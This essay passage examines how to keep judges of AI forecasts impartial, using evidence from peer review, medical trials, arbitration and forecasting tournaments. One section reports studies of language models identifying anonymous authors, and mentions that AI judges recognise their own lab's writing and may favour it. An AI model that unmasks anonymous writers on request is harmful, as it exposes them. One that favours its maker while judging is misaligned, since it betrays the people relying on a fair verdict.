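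Hidden names also make it harder for judges to declare that an author is a friend or former colleague. At one of the conferences that Le Goues and colleagues studied, the chair emailed reviewers lists that mixed authors who might have a conflict with randomly chosen ones. A secretariat could similarly ask each judge about conflicts with anyone on a list of 40 names, ten of which belong to the essayists.

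Staff who know the forecasters' names can be biased too. *Editors Are Biased Too* (Srivastava, Bernardino and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the *Functional Ecology* trial and found bias among the journal's editors. So the person who removes the names should not choose the comparison forecasts or answer the judges' questions about the essays.

### Asking judges to guess the author

After handing in their grades, judges should say who they think wrote each forecast, how sure they are and what led them to that guess. Asking earlier would encourage them to guess at authorship while grading.

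In peer review, how often reviewers can identify authors whose names are hidden varies widely. Le Goues and colleagues found that between 74% and 90% of reviews contained no correct guess, though reviewers who guessed were right 72% to 85% of the time. Experts guessed more often than other reviewers but weren't significantly more accurate. In the grant experiment, reviewers correctly named the applicant or research group in 22% of reviews of redacted applications. At *Functional Ecology*, about 60% of reviewers said they knew or suspected who the authors were, and 90% of those guesses were at least partly right. Hiding names still reduced bias there, so it can be useful even when reviewers identify some authors.

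A reviewer who correctly guesses who wrote a paper and grades it highly isn't necessarily showing favouritism. At one of the three computer science conferences, 7% of the papers for which no reviewer guessed an author were accepted, compared with 22% of those for which someone guessed correctly and 25% of those with only wrong guesses. Since papers with only wrong guesses were accepted about as often as those with a correct one, reviewers may have been attributing papers they liked to well-known people.

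Suppose the seven judges have graded the ten prize essays. Each judge then picks who wrote each essay from five plausible names, so random guessing would give about 14 correct answers out of 70. They get 26 right, which would happen by luck less than one time in a thousand. Before the judging, the secretariat had noted that two essays would be hard to disguise.

| Essays | Guesses | Correct answers expected by luck | Actual correct answers |
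|---|---|---|---|
| Two that were hard to disguise | 14 | 2.8 | 13 |
| The other eight | 56 | 11.2 | 13 |

The redaction clearly failed for two essays. For the other eight, luck alone would produce 13 or more correct answers about 32% of the time. (These probabilities are rough, since judges who move in the same circles tend to make the same guesses.)

The organiser should announce that the judges recognised those two authors, but it shouldn't assume that their grades are biased. It could ask people who know software but don't follow AI forecasters to grade the two essays again. If the new grades are similar, recognition probably did little harm. The other eight grades can stand, although the test doesn't prove that those authors were well hidden. Judges who recognised one essay in ten and guessed the rest would average about 16 correct answers, and 13 would not be surprisingly low for them.

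### Famous forecasts

Anyone who follows AI would recognise *AI 2027* by its month-by-month story, however thoroughly the secretariat rewrote it. Removing the story would remove much of what the judges have to grade.

Splitting a famous forecast into separate claims could help hide its author. A prediction about a leading AI company's revenue could come from any of a dozen forecasters, and the secretariat could mix it with similar predictions by other people. This works less well for claims that depend on the rest of the scenario, such as how much AI will speed up AI research. For those, the organiser should assume that the judges know who the author is and choose judges who have no close tie to that person.

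### Language models that can name an author

Until recently, a judge who wanted to identify an unknown writer had to search the web or know the field well. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, gave a language model, Qwen2.5-72B, the title and abstract of a paper and five possible authors who worked on similar topics. The model ranked the right author first 42% of the time, compared with 11% for twenty graduate researchers. Random guessing would give 20%, so the researchers did worse than chance, and comparing the model with them exaggerates its advantage. The model still did twice as well as chance with very little text, and it is now an old model.

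Current models do far better. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on 15,136 anonymous reviews written for a machine learning conference in 2020. Nobody had published the reviews or their authors' names, so the model could not have memorised the answers. From a single review, with no web access or list of candidates, it named the right person 55% of the time. On a sample of 2,000 reviews, adding the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers raised its accuracy from 55% to 76%. A judge could similarly give a model a platform's public list of forecasters.

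People who have written a lot online are the easiest to identify. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 69% of comments by Reddit users who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the previous year, but only 2% of comments by users with no recent activity there. Prominent AI forecasters, who tend to blog and post often, probably resemble the frequent posters.

AI rewriting only partly hides who wrote a text. When Desai and colleagues had one model disguise the style of a set of private reviews, the share of authors that two models could identify fell from about 41% to 15%. For research papers, the share that Claude Opus 5.5 identified fell only from 35% to 31%, presumably because the ideas were still recognisable. An essay built around an original argument may be as hard to disguise as a paper. Zhang and Zhang (2026) propose a more targeted method in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks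 with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, which is to turn the clues that led an AI agent to an author into instructions for rewriting the text.

A secretariat can use the same models to test its redactions. Desai and colleagues found that a model's rating of how well it knows a person predicts whether it can identify that person's writing. Staff could therefore start by asking the models how well they know each forecaster, to see whose essays need the most rewriting. They could then ask several models to name the author of each redacted essay, and revise any essay whose author a model names correctly. Some essays will remain identifiable however often staff revise them, and the organiser should record which ones.

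Judges should agree not to ask a model who wrote an essay, because models rarely refuse such requests. A judge might also learn the author's name accidentally by pasting an essay into a chatbot for a summary. The organiser could reduce this risk by providing a summary.

Blinding is even less reliable when the judge is an AI model, since the model may recognise the author from the text. Fable 5.2 identified the right lab for 99.8% of texts written by models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Hiding the names of any AI systems that enter the essay contest would therefore do little to prevent self-preference.

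### The OpenReview leak

Names can also leak from the organiser's own files. On 27 November 2025, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major AI conference, learned of a bug in OpenReview, the website that handles its reviews. The bug exposed the names of authors, reviewers and the area chairs who oversee them.

OpenReview fixed the bug about an hour after ICLR learned of it. By then, according to ICLR, people had copied details of more than 10,000 papers (45% of the conference's total), and some may have known of the bug since 11 November. One person posted comments identifying the reviewers of 600 papers. Outsiders harassed reviewers and offered them bribes. ICLR froze the discussions, restored the reviews to their state before the discussion period and gave every paper a new area chair.

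NeurIPS's *Reaffirming our Code of Conduct* acknowledged that the OpenReview leak affected many AI conferences. But ACL Rolling Review's *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025) reported a very minor impact on its process because nearly all its reviews were final.

A forecasting panel may have to keep authors' names secret for years, while a conference has to do so only for months. The secretariat should keep the list that links essays to authors off the website that judges use, and let only one or two people open it. It should also give judges a short period for grading, lock the grades at the end and keep dated copies. If the names leak after that, they can't affect the grades, and if they leak during grading, the organiser can restore a copy from before the leak.

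### What judges lose by not knowing

A forecaster's track record helps people decide whether to believe a new forecast. If two people make opposite predictions for 2035, it makes sense to pay more attention to the one who has been right more often. The record matters much less once judges can compare the forecast with the result. A good record also shouldn't earn extra marks when a prize rewards one essay's reasoning.

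Some information about the author is still relevant. *Maximizing the Quality and Reporting Standards of Autism Intervention Science* points out that reviewers of an anonymous trial report can't check it against the trial's public registration. Judges of an anonymous forecast similarly can't check whether its author published a different probability elsewhere. Someone who makes ten contradictory forecasts will have one that looks impressive. The secretariat can search for such contradictions and report them without naming the author. It can also supply redacted passages from the author's other writing of the same period if a prediction is vague.

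If judges need to consider track records, the secretariat can describe them in broad terms, such as "among the most accurate fifth of forecasters on this platform". An exact score might let a judge find the forecaster on a public leaderboard.

Another option is to reveal the names after judges have submitted their grades. Shah studied a theoretical computer science conference that did this and then let reviewers change their scores. Reviewers changed the overall score in 32 of the 451 reviews analysed (7%), and the changes were not significantly related to the prestige of the authors' institutions. Late disclosure thus seems to have caused little favouritism, but the small number of changes also suggests that few reviewers found the names useful.

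An organiser who reveals names this way should keep the grades from before and after the reveal and require a written reason for every change. "The author's other essay shows that 'routine' did not include debugging" would be a good reason to change a grade, but "this author is usually right" would not.

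## Hiding who gains from each ruling

An organiser can try to keep the judges who rule on the 2030 question from learning who nominated them, what people forecast, what the betting odds are and who wins under each answer. If judges know that most forecasters expect a Yes, they may hesitate to rule No because thousands of people would lose points. If they know that a lab nominated them, they may lean towards the answer the lab wants. Hiding the forecasters' names does little to keep this panel impartial, because it may never read their essays.

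### How medical trials hide the treatment

The closest working model comes from medicine. Suppose a patient in a trial comparing a new heart drug with an older one arrives at hospital with chest pain. The patient's own doctor could decide whether it was a heart attack, but may know which drug the patient took and may hope that the new one works. Many large trials therefore leave the decision to a committee of specialists who don't know which drug it was. *When do we need clinical endpoint adjudication in clinical trials?* (Held, 2018) describes how these committees usually work.

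The organisers first set the definition. Held notes that researchers had used several definitions of bleeding, which made studies hard to compare, until an expert group drew up standard criteria. A written charter names the committee and sets out its procedure. For the 2030 panel, this would mean agreeing on what "median engineer" means before anyone looks at a test result.

An office outside the committee then collects a predefined set of documents for each case, such as hospital notes, heart traces and scans, and checks that nothing is missing.

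Staff also remove anything that gives away the treatment. In *Propranolol for familial cerebral cavernous malformation (Treat_CCM)*, a drug trial for a disorder of the brain's blood vessels, trained members of the trial's secretariat do this. Some clues can remain, such as an X-ray showing ceramic material that surgeons used only in the new treatment. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) excluded such trials from its review for this reason. A blinded committee can also inherit the bias of whoever wrote the summary, if that person knew the treatment, according to *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible*.

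Two reviewers usually judge each case separately. In *The effect of SENATOR*, a trial of software that checks older patients' treatment, reviewers of doubtful cases don't know what the patient's hospital concluded, and nobody reviews a case from their own hospital.

The last step is a rule for disagreements. In *Aspirin to target arterial events in chronic kidney disease (ATTACK)*, two reviewers discuss the case and the chair decides if they can't agree. The SENATOR trial brings in more reviewers, up to five in total. Held found little scientific evidence on which process is best. Kahan, Feagan and Jairath (2017), in *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials*, compared several in simulations and recommended choosing mainly by how often assessors make mistakes, how much those mistakes overlap, and what the assessments cost.

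A forecasting panel could use extra reviewers in the same way. Suppose it has to grade 200 pieces of software as pass or fail, and each grader is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. Two graders will agree on the right grade 81% of the time and on the wrong one 1%. A third grader settles the other 18%. The final grade is right about 97% of the time, the same as if three people had graded everything, but this takes about 436 gradings instead of 600. If the graders share a bias, the third will often repeat the others' mistake.

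### Assessors who knew the treatment

Hróbjartsson and colleagues looked for trials in which assessors who knew the treatment and assessors who didn't judged the same yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a wound had healed. They could analyse 21 trials with 4,391 patients. Because both kinds of assessor judged nearly all the same patients, differences between good and bad trials can't explain a gap between the two sets of judgments.

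The researchers measured each treatment's benefit with an odds ratio, the odds of failure under the new treatment divided by the odds under the old one, so a lower ratio makes the new treatment look better. On average, the odds ratio from assessors who knew the treatment was 0.64 times that from blinded assessors (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), an exaggeration of 36%.

Suppose blinded assessors count 40 failures among 100 patients on the old treatment and 30 among 100 on the new one. If the first count stayed the same, an exaggeration of 36% would lower the second to about 22, which would take only eight misjudged patients out of 200. In the real trials, regrading a median of 3% of the patients would have removed the bias.

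Knowing which treatment a patient received led assessors to count 18% fewer failures than blinded assessors did among patients on the old treatment, and 35% fewer among those on the new one. Yet in the 12 trials with suitable data, the two kinds of assessor agreed on a median of 78% of patients. Judges can therefore agree about most of the evidence and still reach a biased total.

Equally few grading errors could change the 2030 ruling. Suppose the median engineer passes 121 of 200 test tasks and the AI would pass 118 if graded correctly. Three lenient grades would raise the AI's score to 121, and "as well as the median engineer" would then count as true on that test.

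Assessors show a similar bias when they score outcomes on a scale. A 2013 follow-up by Hróbjartsson's team found that assessors who knew which treatment a patient had received exaggerated its effect by 0.23 standard deviations (reported in Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016, *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*).

### A larger study that found no average effect

In *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, a study known as MetaBLIND, Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020) compared trials that used blinding with trials that didn't. They made the comparison within each of 142 meta-analyses, which pool trials of similar treatments and together included 1,153 trials.

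The team examined 46 meta-analyses, with 397 trials, of outcomes that called for an assessor's judgement. The average ratio was 1.01, with a 95% credible interval from 0.86 to 1.18, so trials with unblinded assessors did not report larger benefits on average. The ratio for the most subjective outcomes was 1.10, which also showed no exaggeration, though the estimate was imprecise. Hróbjartsson was also on this team, which called the result surprising.

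### How both results can be right

The two intervals overlap between 0.86 and 0.96, so both studies are consistent with an average exaggeration of 4% to 14%, and chance could explain much of their disagreement.

MetaBLIND also compared blinded trials with separate unblinded trials, which may differ in other ways. Moustgaard and colleagues suggest that unblinded trials may more often test a treatment under everyday conditions, where it works less well. Suppose a treatment's true odds ratio is 0.80 in a tightly controlled, blinded trial and 0.90 in an everyday, unblinded one. If hopeful assessors in the unblinded trial bring the reported figure down to 0.80, comparing the two trials would show no bias, even though those assessors were biased.

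The two studies also covered different areas of medicine. In the earlier review, 15 of the 21 trials studied surgery or another procedure, whereas 65% of the MetaBLIND trials tested drugs. MetaBLIND could use only topics on which some researchers had used blinding and others hadn't, which excludes topics on which everyone uses blinding because they consider it essential.

Finally, an average combines hopeful assessors with neutral ones. If assessors in a quarter of trials exaggerated by 36% and the rest were unbiased, the average ratio would be about 0.89, inside MetaBLIND's interval. Hróbjartsson and colleagues found ratios from 0.02 to 14.4 in individual trials and advised against using their average as a correction.

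Within-trial comparisons are the better guide for a forecasting panel because they isolate the effect of what the assessor knows. Judges who own shares or have made bets also probably resemble hopeful assessors more than neutral ones. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a later review of both kinds of evidence, also places more confidence in the within-trial comparisons. But MetaBLIND is a good reason not to promise forecasters that blinding will remove a large bias. MetaBLIND still recommends blinding wherever it is feasible, until someone has repeated the study.

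Blinded committees seem to matter most when a result is close. *Assessment of the End Point Adjudication Process* found that independent reviewers barely changed the estimated treatment effect in a stroke trial of 4,881 patients, where the local doctors were already well blinded. *Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials* also found mostly small differences, but the result of one trial, PARAGON-HF, was borderline under the committee's verdicts and nominally positive under the local doctors'.

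The committee may have been wrong about PARAGON-HF. A committee that sees only a file may reject a real event because a document is missing. Similarly, a secretariat that removes too much from the 2030 evidence could make the panel more likely to rule No, since judges can't credit an AI with work they can't verify.

### Hiding who nominated a judge

Arbitration has a procedure for keeping appointments secret. The International Institute for Conflict Prevention and Resolution (CPR), an organisation that administers arbitrations, introduced "screened selection" in 2013, according to Troutman's *The 2018 Update to the CPR's Non-Administered Arbitration Rules*. Under CPR's *2019 Administered Arbitration Rules* (2019), it is the default for tribunals of three:

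1. Each side may suggest candidates, provided it hasn't discussed the case with them.
2. CPR sends both sides one list of candidates, with their disclosures.
3. Within 10 days, each side ranks three names and may object to anyone on the list as not independent or impartial.
4. CPR decides the objections and appoints each side's highest-ranked eligible candidate.
5. Nobody tells the arbitrators which side chose them, and neither side may contact them privately about the case.

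CPR appoints the chair separately, from a list that both sides rank. If a side later challenges one of the screened arbitrators, CPR can ask the tribunal for comments without revealing who complained.

CPR's *Screened Selection Offers Best of Both Worlds* accepts that the screen will sometimes fail because some arbitrators will work out who chose them. They should then tell both sides and their colleagues, and the case continues without the screen. A forecasting panel would have the same problem. If C joined after closing the bet, C would probably guess that the nomination came from other critics.

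When the screen works, it should reduce the affiliation effect that Puig and Strezhnev found, but the selection effect remains because each side still gets the person it prefers.

Suppose five candidates range from one who is sure the answer is Yes to one who is sure it is No. A lab ranks them in that order, and a group of critics ranks them in reverse. Screened selection seats the two most extreme candidates, and neither knows who chose them.

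Adding the two rankings together wouldn't help, because every candidate would total 6 (1 + 5, 2 + 4, 3 + 3 and so on). But if each side could strike out the two candidates it liked least, only the middle one would be left.

CPR's *Shall We Have an Adult Conversation About Legitimacy?* has a similar aim. It proposes that, by default, both sides agree on every member of a three-person tribunal. For the 2030 panel, the secretariat could list 21 qualified people and let representatives of the labs and of their critics each strike seven. If both struck the same person, the secretariat would draw lots among those who remained. Either side could, however, use its strikes to remove the best-informed candidates.

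### What the 2030 panel can hide

| Fact | Can the organiser hide it? |
|---|---|
| Community forecast | Partly, since judges may have seen it in earlier years |
| Betting odds | Partly, if judges agree not to look them up |
| Which forecasters would gain | Mostly, apart from well-known ones |
| Who nominated each judge | Usually, if nominators don't contact the judges |
| Lab names in test results | Often, unless a judge recognises the model |
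| That AI labs may want a Yes | No |
| A judge's own shares, bet or forecast | No |

To hide lab names, the secretariat would call the models "System 1" and "System 2" and remove logos, prices and release dates. Judges may still recognize a famous model from its writing style or from a score its maker has advertised. The secretariat can round the scores, but the rounding shouldn't hide a difference that matters to the ruling.

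Even with all of this hidden, the panel would be less blind than a medical committee. A reviewer who decides whether a patient had a heart attack doesn't know which verdict would make the new drug look better. A judge on the 2030 panel always knows which answer is Yes, so a judge who would lose $10,000 on a Yes can tell which ruling would avoid that loss without seeing the odds or the lab names.

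Blinding can be more effective when judges grade individual pieces of evidence. If the panel is grading programs written by engineers and by AI systems, the secretariat can put them all in one format and mix them together, so that graders can't tell which are which and can't favour one side.

Some medical trials rely on blinding so heavily that they let people with a stake in the result act as judges. In *Avoiding routine gastric residual volume measurement in neonatal critical care*, a trial of a feeding practice for newborn babies, the reviewers all helped to apply for the trial's funding. The organisers consider the risk of bias minimal because the reviewers don't know how the hospital treated each baby. Reviewers also don't judge cases from their own hospitals.

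By the same reasoning, even A, the lab employee, could grade the mixed programs. But A sees AI-written code every day and may recognise it, particularly if A's own lab made the model. The organiser could ask graders afterwards to guess each program's origin, as with the prize essays. *Blinding of outcome assessors and its association with outcome* (van der Ende, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2022) used the same kind of check in a stroke trial. But the check would reveal a failure only after A had graded everything, so choosing graders without ties is safer.

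### Releasing the evidence in stages

Some facts can bias judges but are also relevant to the ruling, so the organiser can't withhold them permanently. Forensic scientists handle such facts with a method called linear sequential unmasking. A fingerprint examiner, for example, writes down the features of the print from the crime scene before seeing the suspect's print. Otherwise the examiner may find features in a blurred print because the suspect's print has them. According to *Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025), the FBI moved towards this approach partly because of circular reasoning in the Mayfield case, in which it wrongly identified a man from a fingerprint.

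An expanded version of the method covers other kinds of evidence. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* gives its three criteria for the order: experts should start with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. They also document any later change to their first analysis, as *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains. No one appears to have tested the method on rulings about AI forecasts, but the 2030 panel could adapt it as follows:

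| Stage | What judges receive | What they record before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question and its criteria | What they think each disputed term means |
| 2 | Unlabelled work by engineers and AI systems | A grade for each piece |
| 3 | Which work was by AI, and the other test results, without lab names | A first vote, Yes or No, with a confidence level |
| 4 | Lab names, who ran and paid for each test, and witnesses' answers | A second vote, with a reason for any change |
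| 5 | The other judges' votes and arguments | A final vote, by secret ballot |
| 6 | The community forecast, the odds and the nominators | Nothing, because the ruling is final |

After stage 1, the panel should agree on one meaning for each term, by majority vote if necessary. Otherwise a judge who disliked the test results could redefine "median engineer" to get the answer they wanted.

The secretariat would lock each record before releasing anything more. *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making* describes an experiment with the same safeguard. Participants decided how someone had died after reading either the autopsy findings or background information that hinted at suicide or murder. They couldn't revise that answer when they received the rest. Judges on the panel could vote differently the next time, but their earlier vote would stay on file, so the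 organiser could see what had changed their minds.

The stage 3 vote is the closest the panel comes to a blinded verdict. Judges learn the lab names afterwards, at stage 4, because the names are partly relevant. A lab that tests its own product may choose favourable tasks, so judges need to know who ran a test before they decide how far to trust the result. Suppose the panel votes four to three for No at stage 3 and four to three for Yes at stage 4. If one judge changed sides on learning that an independent institute had run the most impressive test, knowing the names improved the ruling. If the judge can point only to the lab's reputation, the organiser should ask the panel to discuss the change before the final vote.

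It is harder to decide whether judges should see the community forecast, because it may contain real information. If thousands of people who have followed the evidence put the chance of Yes at 97%, a judge about to vote No might reasonably wonder what they have noticed. But forecasters are trying to predict the panel's ruling. If the panel follows the forecast, each group is relying on the other, and an early mistake by forecasters could lead to a wrong ruling that appears to confirm the forecast. Before stage 3, the secretariat can instead invite forecasters to submit evidence that the file lacks, and pass it to the judges without the forecasters' probabilities.

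## Publishing the reasons for a ruling

After the final secret ballot, the organiser could announce only that the panel had ruled No by five votes to two. Forecasters could check the judges' declarations and see that nobody with a large stake had voted, but they couldn't tell whether the panel had applied the question's criteria or others it preferred.

Suppose all five judges in the majority voted No because few companies had dismissed their engineers, although the question is about what AI *could* do. None of them has a conflict of interest, so disclosure and recusal would not have prevented the mistake. But one published sentence of explanation would be enough for an outsider to see that the panel had answered a different question.

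Published reasons can also reveal a double standard. If the panel dismisses a successful trial because the firm chose easy projects, an outsider can check whether it also dismissed a failed trial in which the firm chose hard ones. Scott Alexander's post about Imagen also explained why he had failed DALL-E 2, so readers could see that he had been lenient with Imagen.

Reasons can also make later rulings more predictable. If the 2030 panel decides that a job includes dealing with customers, a panel that rules on accountants in 2033 should use the same definition or explain why it doesn't. This works only if the first panel states a general rule. In *Bush v. Gore*, which settled the 2000 US presidential election, the Supreme Court wrote that its consideration was "limited to the present circumstances", which gave later courts little to follow. The Parallel Forecast council would have given later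 panels even less, since its members didn't have to explain their votes.

### When having to explain improves judgment

Judges who expect to give reasons may also make better decisions. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on people who expect to justify themselves and found that this expectation can reduce a bias, strengthen it or make no difference. People are most likely to examine their own thinking if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, wants an accurate answer and is interested in the reasoning behind it.

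Psych Safety's *Accountability* summarises an early experiment by Tetlock that shows why it matters when people learn they must explain a verdict. Participants read the evidence in a murder case, with either the incriminating or the exonerating evidence first. Those who didn't have to explain their verdict gave too much weight to whatever they had read first. Knowing from the start that they would have to explain it prevented this, but being told only after reading the evidence did not.

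In another experiment from 1983, participants wrote down their thoughts on controversial political issues. Some expected to explain their opinions to a liberal, some to a conservative and some to a person whose views they didn't know. Participants who knew the listener's views shifted their own towards them. Those who didn't know had no easy way to please the listener, and they considered more arguments on both sides.

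People who have already committed to a decision tend to use their explanations to defend it. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment, and that the kind that does is "predecisional accountability to an unknown audience".

An organiser should therefore tell judges when they join the panel that they will have to publish their reasons. Asking for reasons after the vote would still help outsiders check the ruling, but it would probably do little to improve the ruling.

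It is harder to give judges an audience whose views they don't know. Hiding the community forecast from them helps, but a judge who spends every day with AI researchers, or with their critics, can guess what colleagues hope to read. *Do the Right Thing* tested advertising agency staff in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Having to justify themselves sometimes led them to stress the information most acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate. A National Academies chapter on intelligence analysts similarly notes that an audience may change what analysts say without changing what they think.

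One remedy would be to appoint an outside reader, such as a retired judge or statistician, who has never expressed a view on the question. The judges would know from the start that the reader would ask them about their reasons before the final vote.

### Accountability in a forecasting tournament

In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) ran a ten-month experiment that randomly assigned 1,850 forecasters to be assessed on their accuracy, on the quality of their forecasting process, or equally on both. Participants could answer up to 137 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a given date.

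Half of the process score came from habits that were associated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and including links in explanations. The other half came from ratings by other forecasters, who read the explanations without seeing the probabilities or the authors' names.

The researchers then averaged the forecasts in each group and scored the averages by squared error. On their scale, 0 is perfect, 2 is the worst, and always answering 50% to yes-or-no questions scores 0.5.

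| What the researchers assessed | Average score |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 |
| Accuracy and process | 0.297 |
| Process | 0.330 |

A separate group of forecasters who weren't assessed on anything did worse, scoring 0.411. This is weak evidence that accountability improves forecasts, because Chang and colleagues also recruited this group differently and gave it no training or feedback. Training made no significant difference in a separate comparison, but the differences in recruitment and feedback remain.

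The organiser and the public usually have to assess judges on their reasoning rather than their results, because no later event will settle whether AI "could" have done an engineer's job in 2030. In the table, people assessed on their process were less accurate than people assessed on their results, which seems to count against asking for reasons. The organiser can partly make up for the lack of results by giving the judges practice cases to which it knows the answers.

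Forecasters assessed on their process also shared knowledge more effectively than those assessed only on accuracy, and people who read their explanations made better forecasts. Readers of a ruling, including later panels, might benefit in the same way. But an organiser shouldn't score judges' reasons by counting links or citations, because judges could easily add more without reasoning any better.

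### Awards, opinions and unsigned judgments

Arbitrators normally give reasons and sign their award, and one who disagrees can write a dissent. Many commercial awards are confidential, so they do little to guide later tribunals. Investment awards are public more often, so India could learn before *Devas* what two of the arbitrators in that case had decided in earlier cases.

In most cases that the US Supreme Court hears in full, one justice signs the majority's opinion and any dissenters sign their own. A good dissent identifies the weakest point in the majority's argument, and readers can see whether the majority answers it. A dissent can also preserve a rejected argument for later use. John Marshall Harlan dissented alone when the Court upheld racial segregation on trains in 1896, 58 years before it ruled against segregation in schools.

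The Court of Justice of the European Union publishes a single judgment in each case, with no dissents, and keeps the vote secret. National governments appoint its judges for renewable six-year terms, so the secrecy makes it harder for a government to punish a judge for an unwelcome vote. Judges of AI forecasts who may later want a grant or a job from a lab could benefit from similar protection. But a text that every judge must accept may be vague on the points where they disagreed.

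The US Supreme Court also issues some opinions in the name of the whole court. Justices may still sign dissents from them, as four did in *Bush v. Gore*, and readers can then work out who was in the majority. An AI panel that wants to keep individual votes secret should therefore leave its dissents unsigned too. It could publish one set of reasons for the majority, one for the minority, and the number of votes on each side. If the vote is unanimous, the count will still show how each judge voted.

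### What happened when journals asked reviewers to sign

Medical journals have run randomised trials of signed peer review. In 1998 the *BMJ* sent 125 papers to two reviewers each and told each paper's authors the name of one reviewer, chosen at random. *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews and on reviewers' recommendations* (van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues, 1999) reports that editors rated the named reviewers' work 3.09 out of 5 on average and the anonymous reviewers' work 3.06.

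Signing deterred some reviewers. Among those the journal first approached, 35% of the people asked to be named declined, compared with 23% of the others. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.0499), and only nine of the 44 who refused to be named gave opposition to open review as their main reason. At these rates, an organiser would have to approach about 11 people to fill seven named seats, or about nine to fill seven anonymous ones.

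*Effect on peer review of telling reviewers* (van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans, 2010) reports a second *BMJ* trial, in which the journal told half of its reviewers that their signed reviews might appear online. Quality again hardly changed, though these reviewers spent 182 minutes on the task instead of 157. More than half of the people invited refused to take part, but they didn't know which group they would be in, so the refusals don't measure the effect of publication. Since everyone had heard about the study first, those who most disliked publicity had probably already dropped out.

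A trial at the *British Journal of Psychiatry* found more benefit from signed reviews. *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports by author-suggested and non-author-suggested reviewers* reports that 245 of 322 reviewers agreed to sign, and that the signed reviews were about 5.5% better. *A multi-disciplinary perspective on emergent and future innovations in peer review* adds that the signed reviews were more courteous and more likely to recommend publication.

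When Bruce and colleagues combined the trials, they found that naming reviewers improved their reports by 0.14 standard deviations, a small gain. It also lowered by 44% the odds that a reviewer would recommend rejection, although results varied widely between trials. If half of the anonymous reviewers recommended rejection, about 36% of the named ones would. The named reviewers may have been fairer or more timid, but we can't tell which because nobody knows how many papers deserved rejection. In *Survey on open peer review*, 65% of respondents expected named reviewers to be less likely to criticise strongly. A named judge might similarly hesitate to give a famous forecaster a low grade.

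Journals can also publish reviews without names. Bravo, Grimaldo and colleagues (2019), in *The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior*, studied five journals that published all the reviews of accepted papers and let each reviewer decide whether to be named. The share of invited reviewers who agreed to review fell from 43.6% to 30.9%. But the share was also falling at comparable journals, and the researchers found no significant effect after adjusting for that trend. The study wasn't a randomised trial, but it covered 18,525 reviews.

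Only 8.1% of the reviewers agreed to be named, and they gave noticeably more favourable recommendations than the rest. An organiser should not let each judge choose whether to sign, because the public would mostly learn the names of judges who had ruled favourably.

Experts may be especially reluctant to be named when their own forecasting record is being studied. According to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), Tetlock had to promise professionals anonymity before they would take part in his early research. Judges may be easier to recruit because they assess other people's forecasts, but a ruling can also embarrass the judge who made it.

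### Threats over a $14 million bet

The case for secrecy is stronger when a ruling decides who gets paid. On 10 March 2026 an Iranian missile hit a forest outside Beit Shemesh, an Israeli city near Jerusalem, without injuring anyone. Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of *The Times of Israel*, reported this in a short post. On Polymarket, a large prediction market, people had wagered more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. An intercepted missile didn't count as a strike under the market's rules. Fabian said in an interview broadcast by KWIT (2026) that people who had bet on No wanted his report to say that only fragments had fallen.

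In *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket*, Fabian (2026) reports first receiving polite emails from strangers asking for a correction to an article. Someone then circulated a forged reply in which Fabian appeared to agree, and a bettor offered another journalist part of his winnings for persuading Fabian to change the article.

A few days later, a man calling himself Haim wrote that if the group lost $900,000, "we will invest no less than that to finish you". He referred to Fabian's parents, siblings and neighbourhood. One message, which the Washington Post reviewed for a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), gave Fabian 90 minutes to "update the lie". Fabian left the article unchanged and went to the police. Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts involved and would pass their details to the authorities.

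Bettors threatened Fabian because his article was evidence, even though he had no say in how Polymarket resolved the question. A named judge with a vote would be a more obvious target. But if an organiser hid only the judges' names, bettors could still threaten the witnesses who had tested the AI systems. The secretariat should offer those witnesses anonymity too, once it has checked their identities and ties.

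Haim's messages included deadlines because a change to the article was worth money only before the market paid out. Threatening a judge would likewise be most useful before a ruling is final. The organiser can therefore keep individual votes and the authorship of drafts secret until the ruling is final. Someone who has lost $900,000 may still want revenge after that, so for a question with heavy betting the organiser could wait another year.

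The judges' names and declarations should be public from the start, even though this leaves the judges open to threats. Keeping the whole panel anonymous would go too far, because forecasters can't object to a judge's conflict if they don't know who the judge is. Judges should report any approach to the secretariat on the same day, and the secretariat should report any threat to the police.

Secret votes also make bribery less attractive. If the panel announces only a result of five to two, someone who paid a judge to vote Yes can't check whether the judge did so. Publishing a signed opinion from each judge would let the briber check immediately.

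### Rationalisation and candour

A judge who wants to rule No for bad reasons can usually find a respectable argument for it. The political experts in Tetlock's research had plausible explanations for their failed predictions, and a panel of clever people can surely produce plausible explanations for its rulings. Published reasons let outsiders test the judge's argument, but they don't show why the judge chose it. This matters less if the argument is sound, because the ruling is correct whatever the judge's motives.

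The records that judges make at each stage of the evidence give some protection against arguments invented afterwards. If a judge graded a trial as reliable before learning which systems had done well, and later called it worthless, the secretariat can ask the judge to explain the change in the published reasons. The panel can also write down, before it sees the main results, what result would lead it to rule Yes, so that it can't easily move the threshold later.

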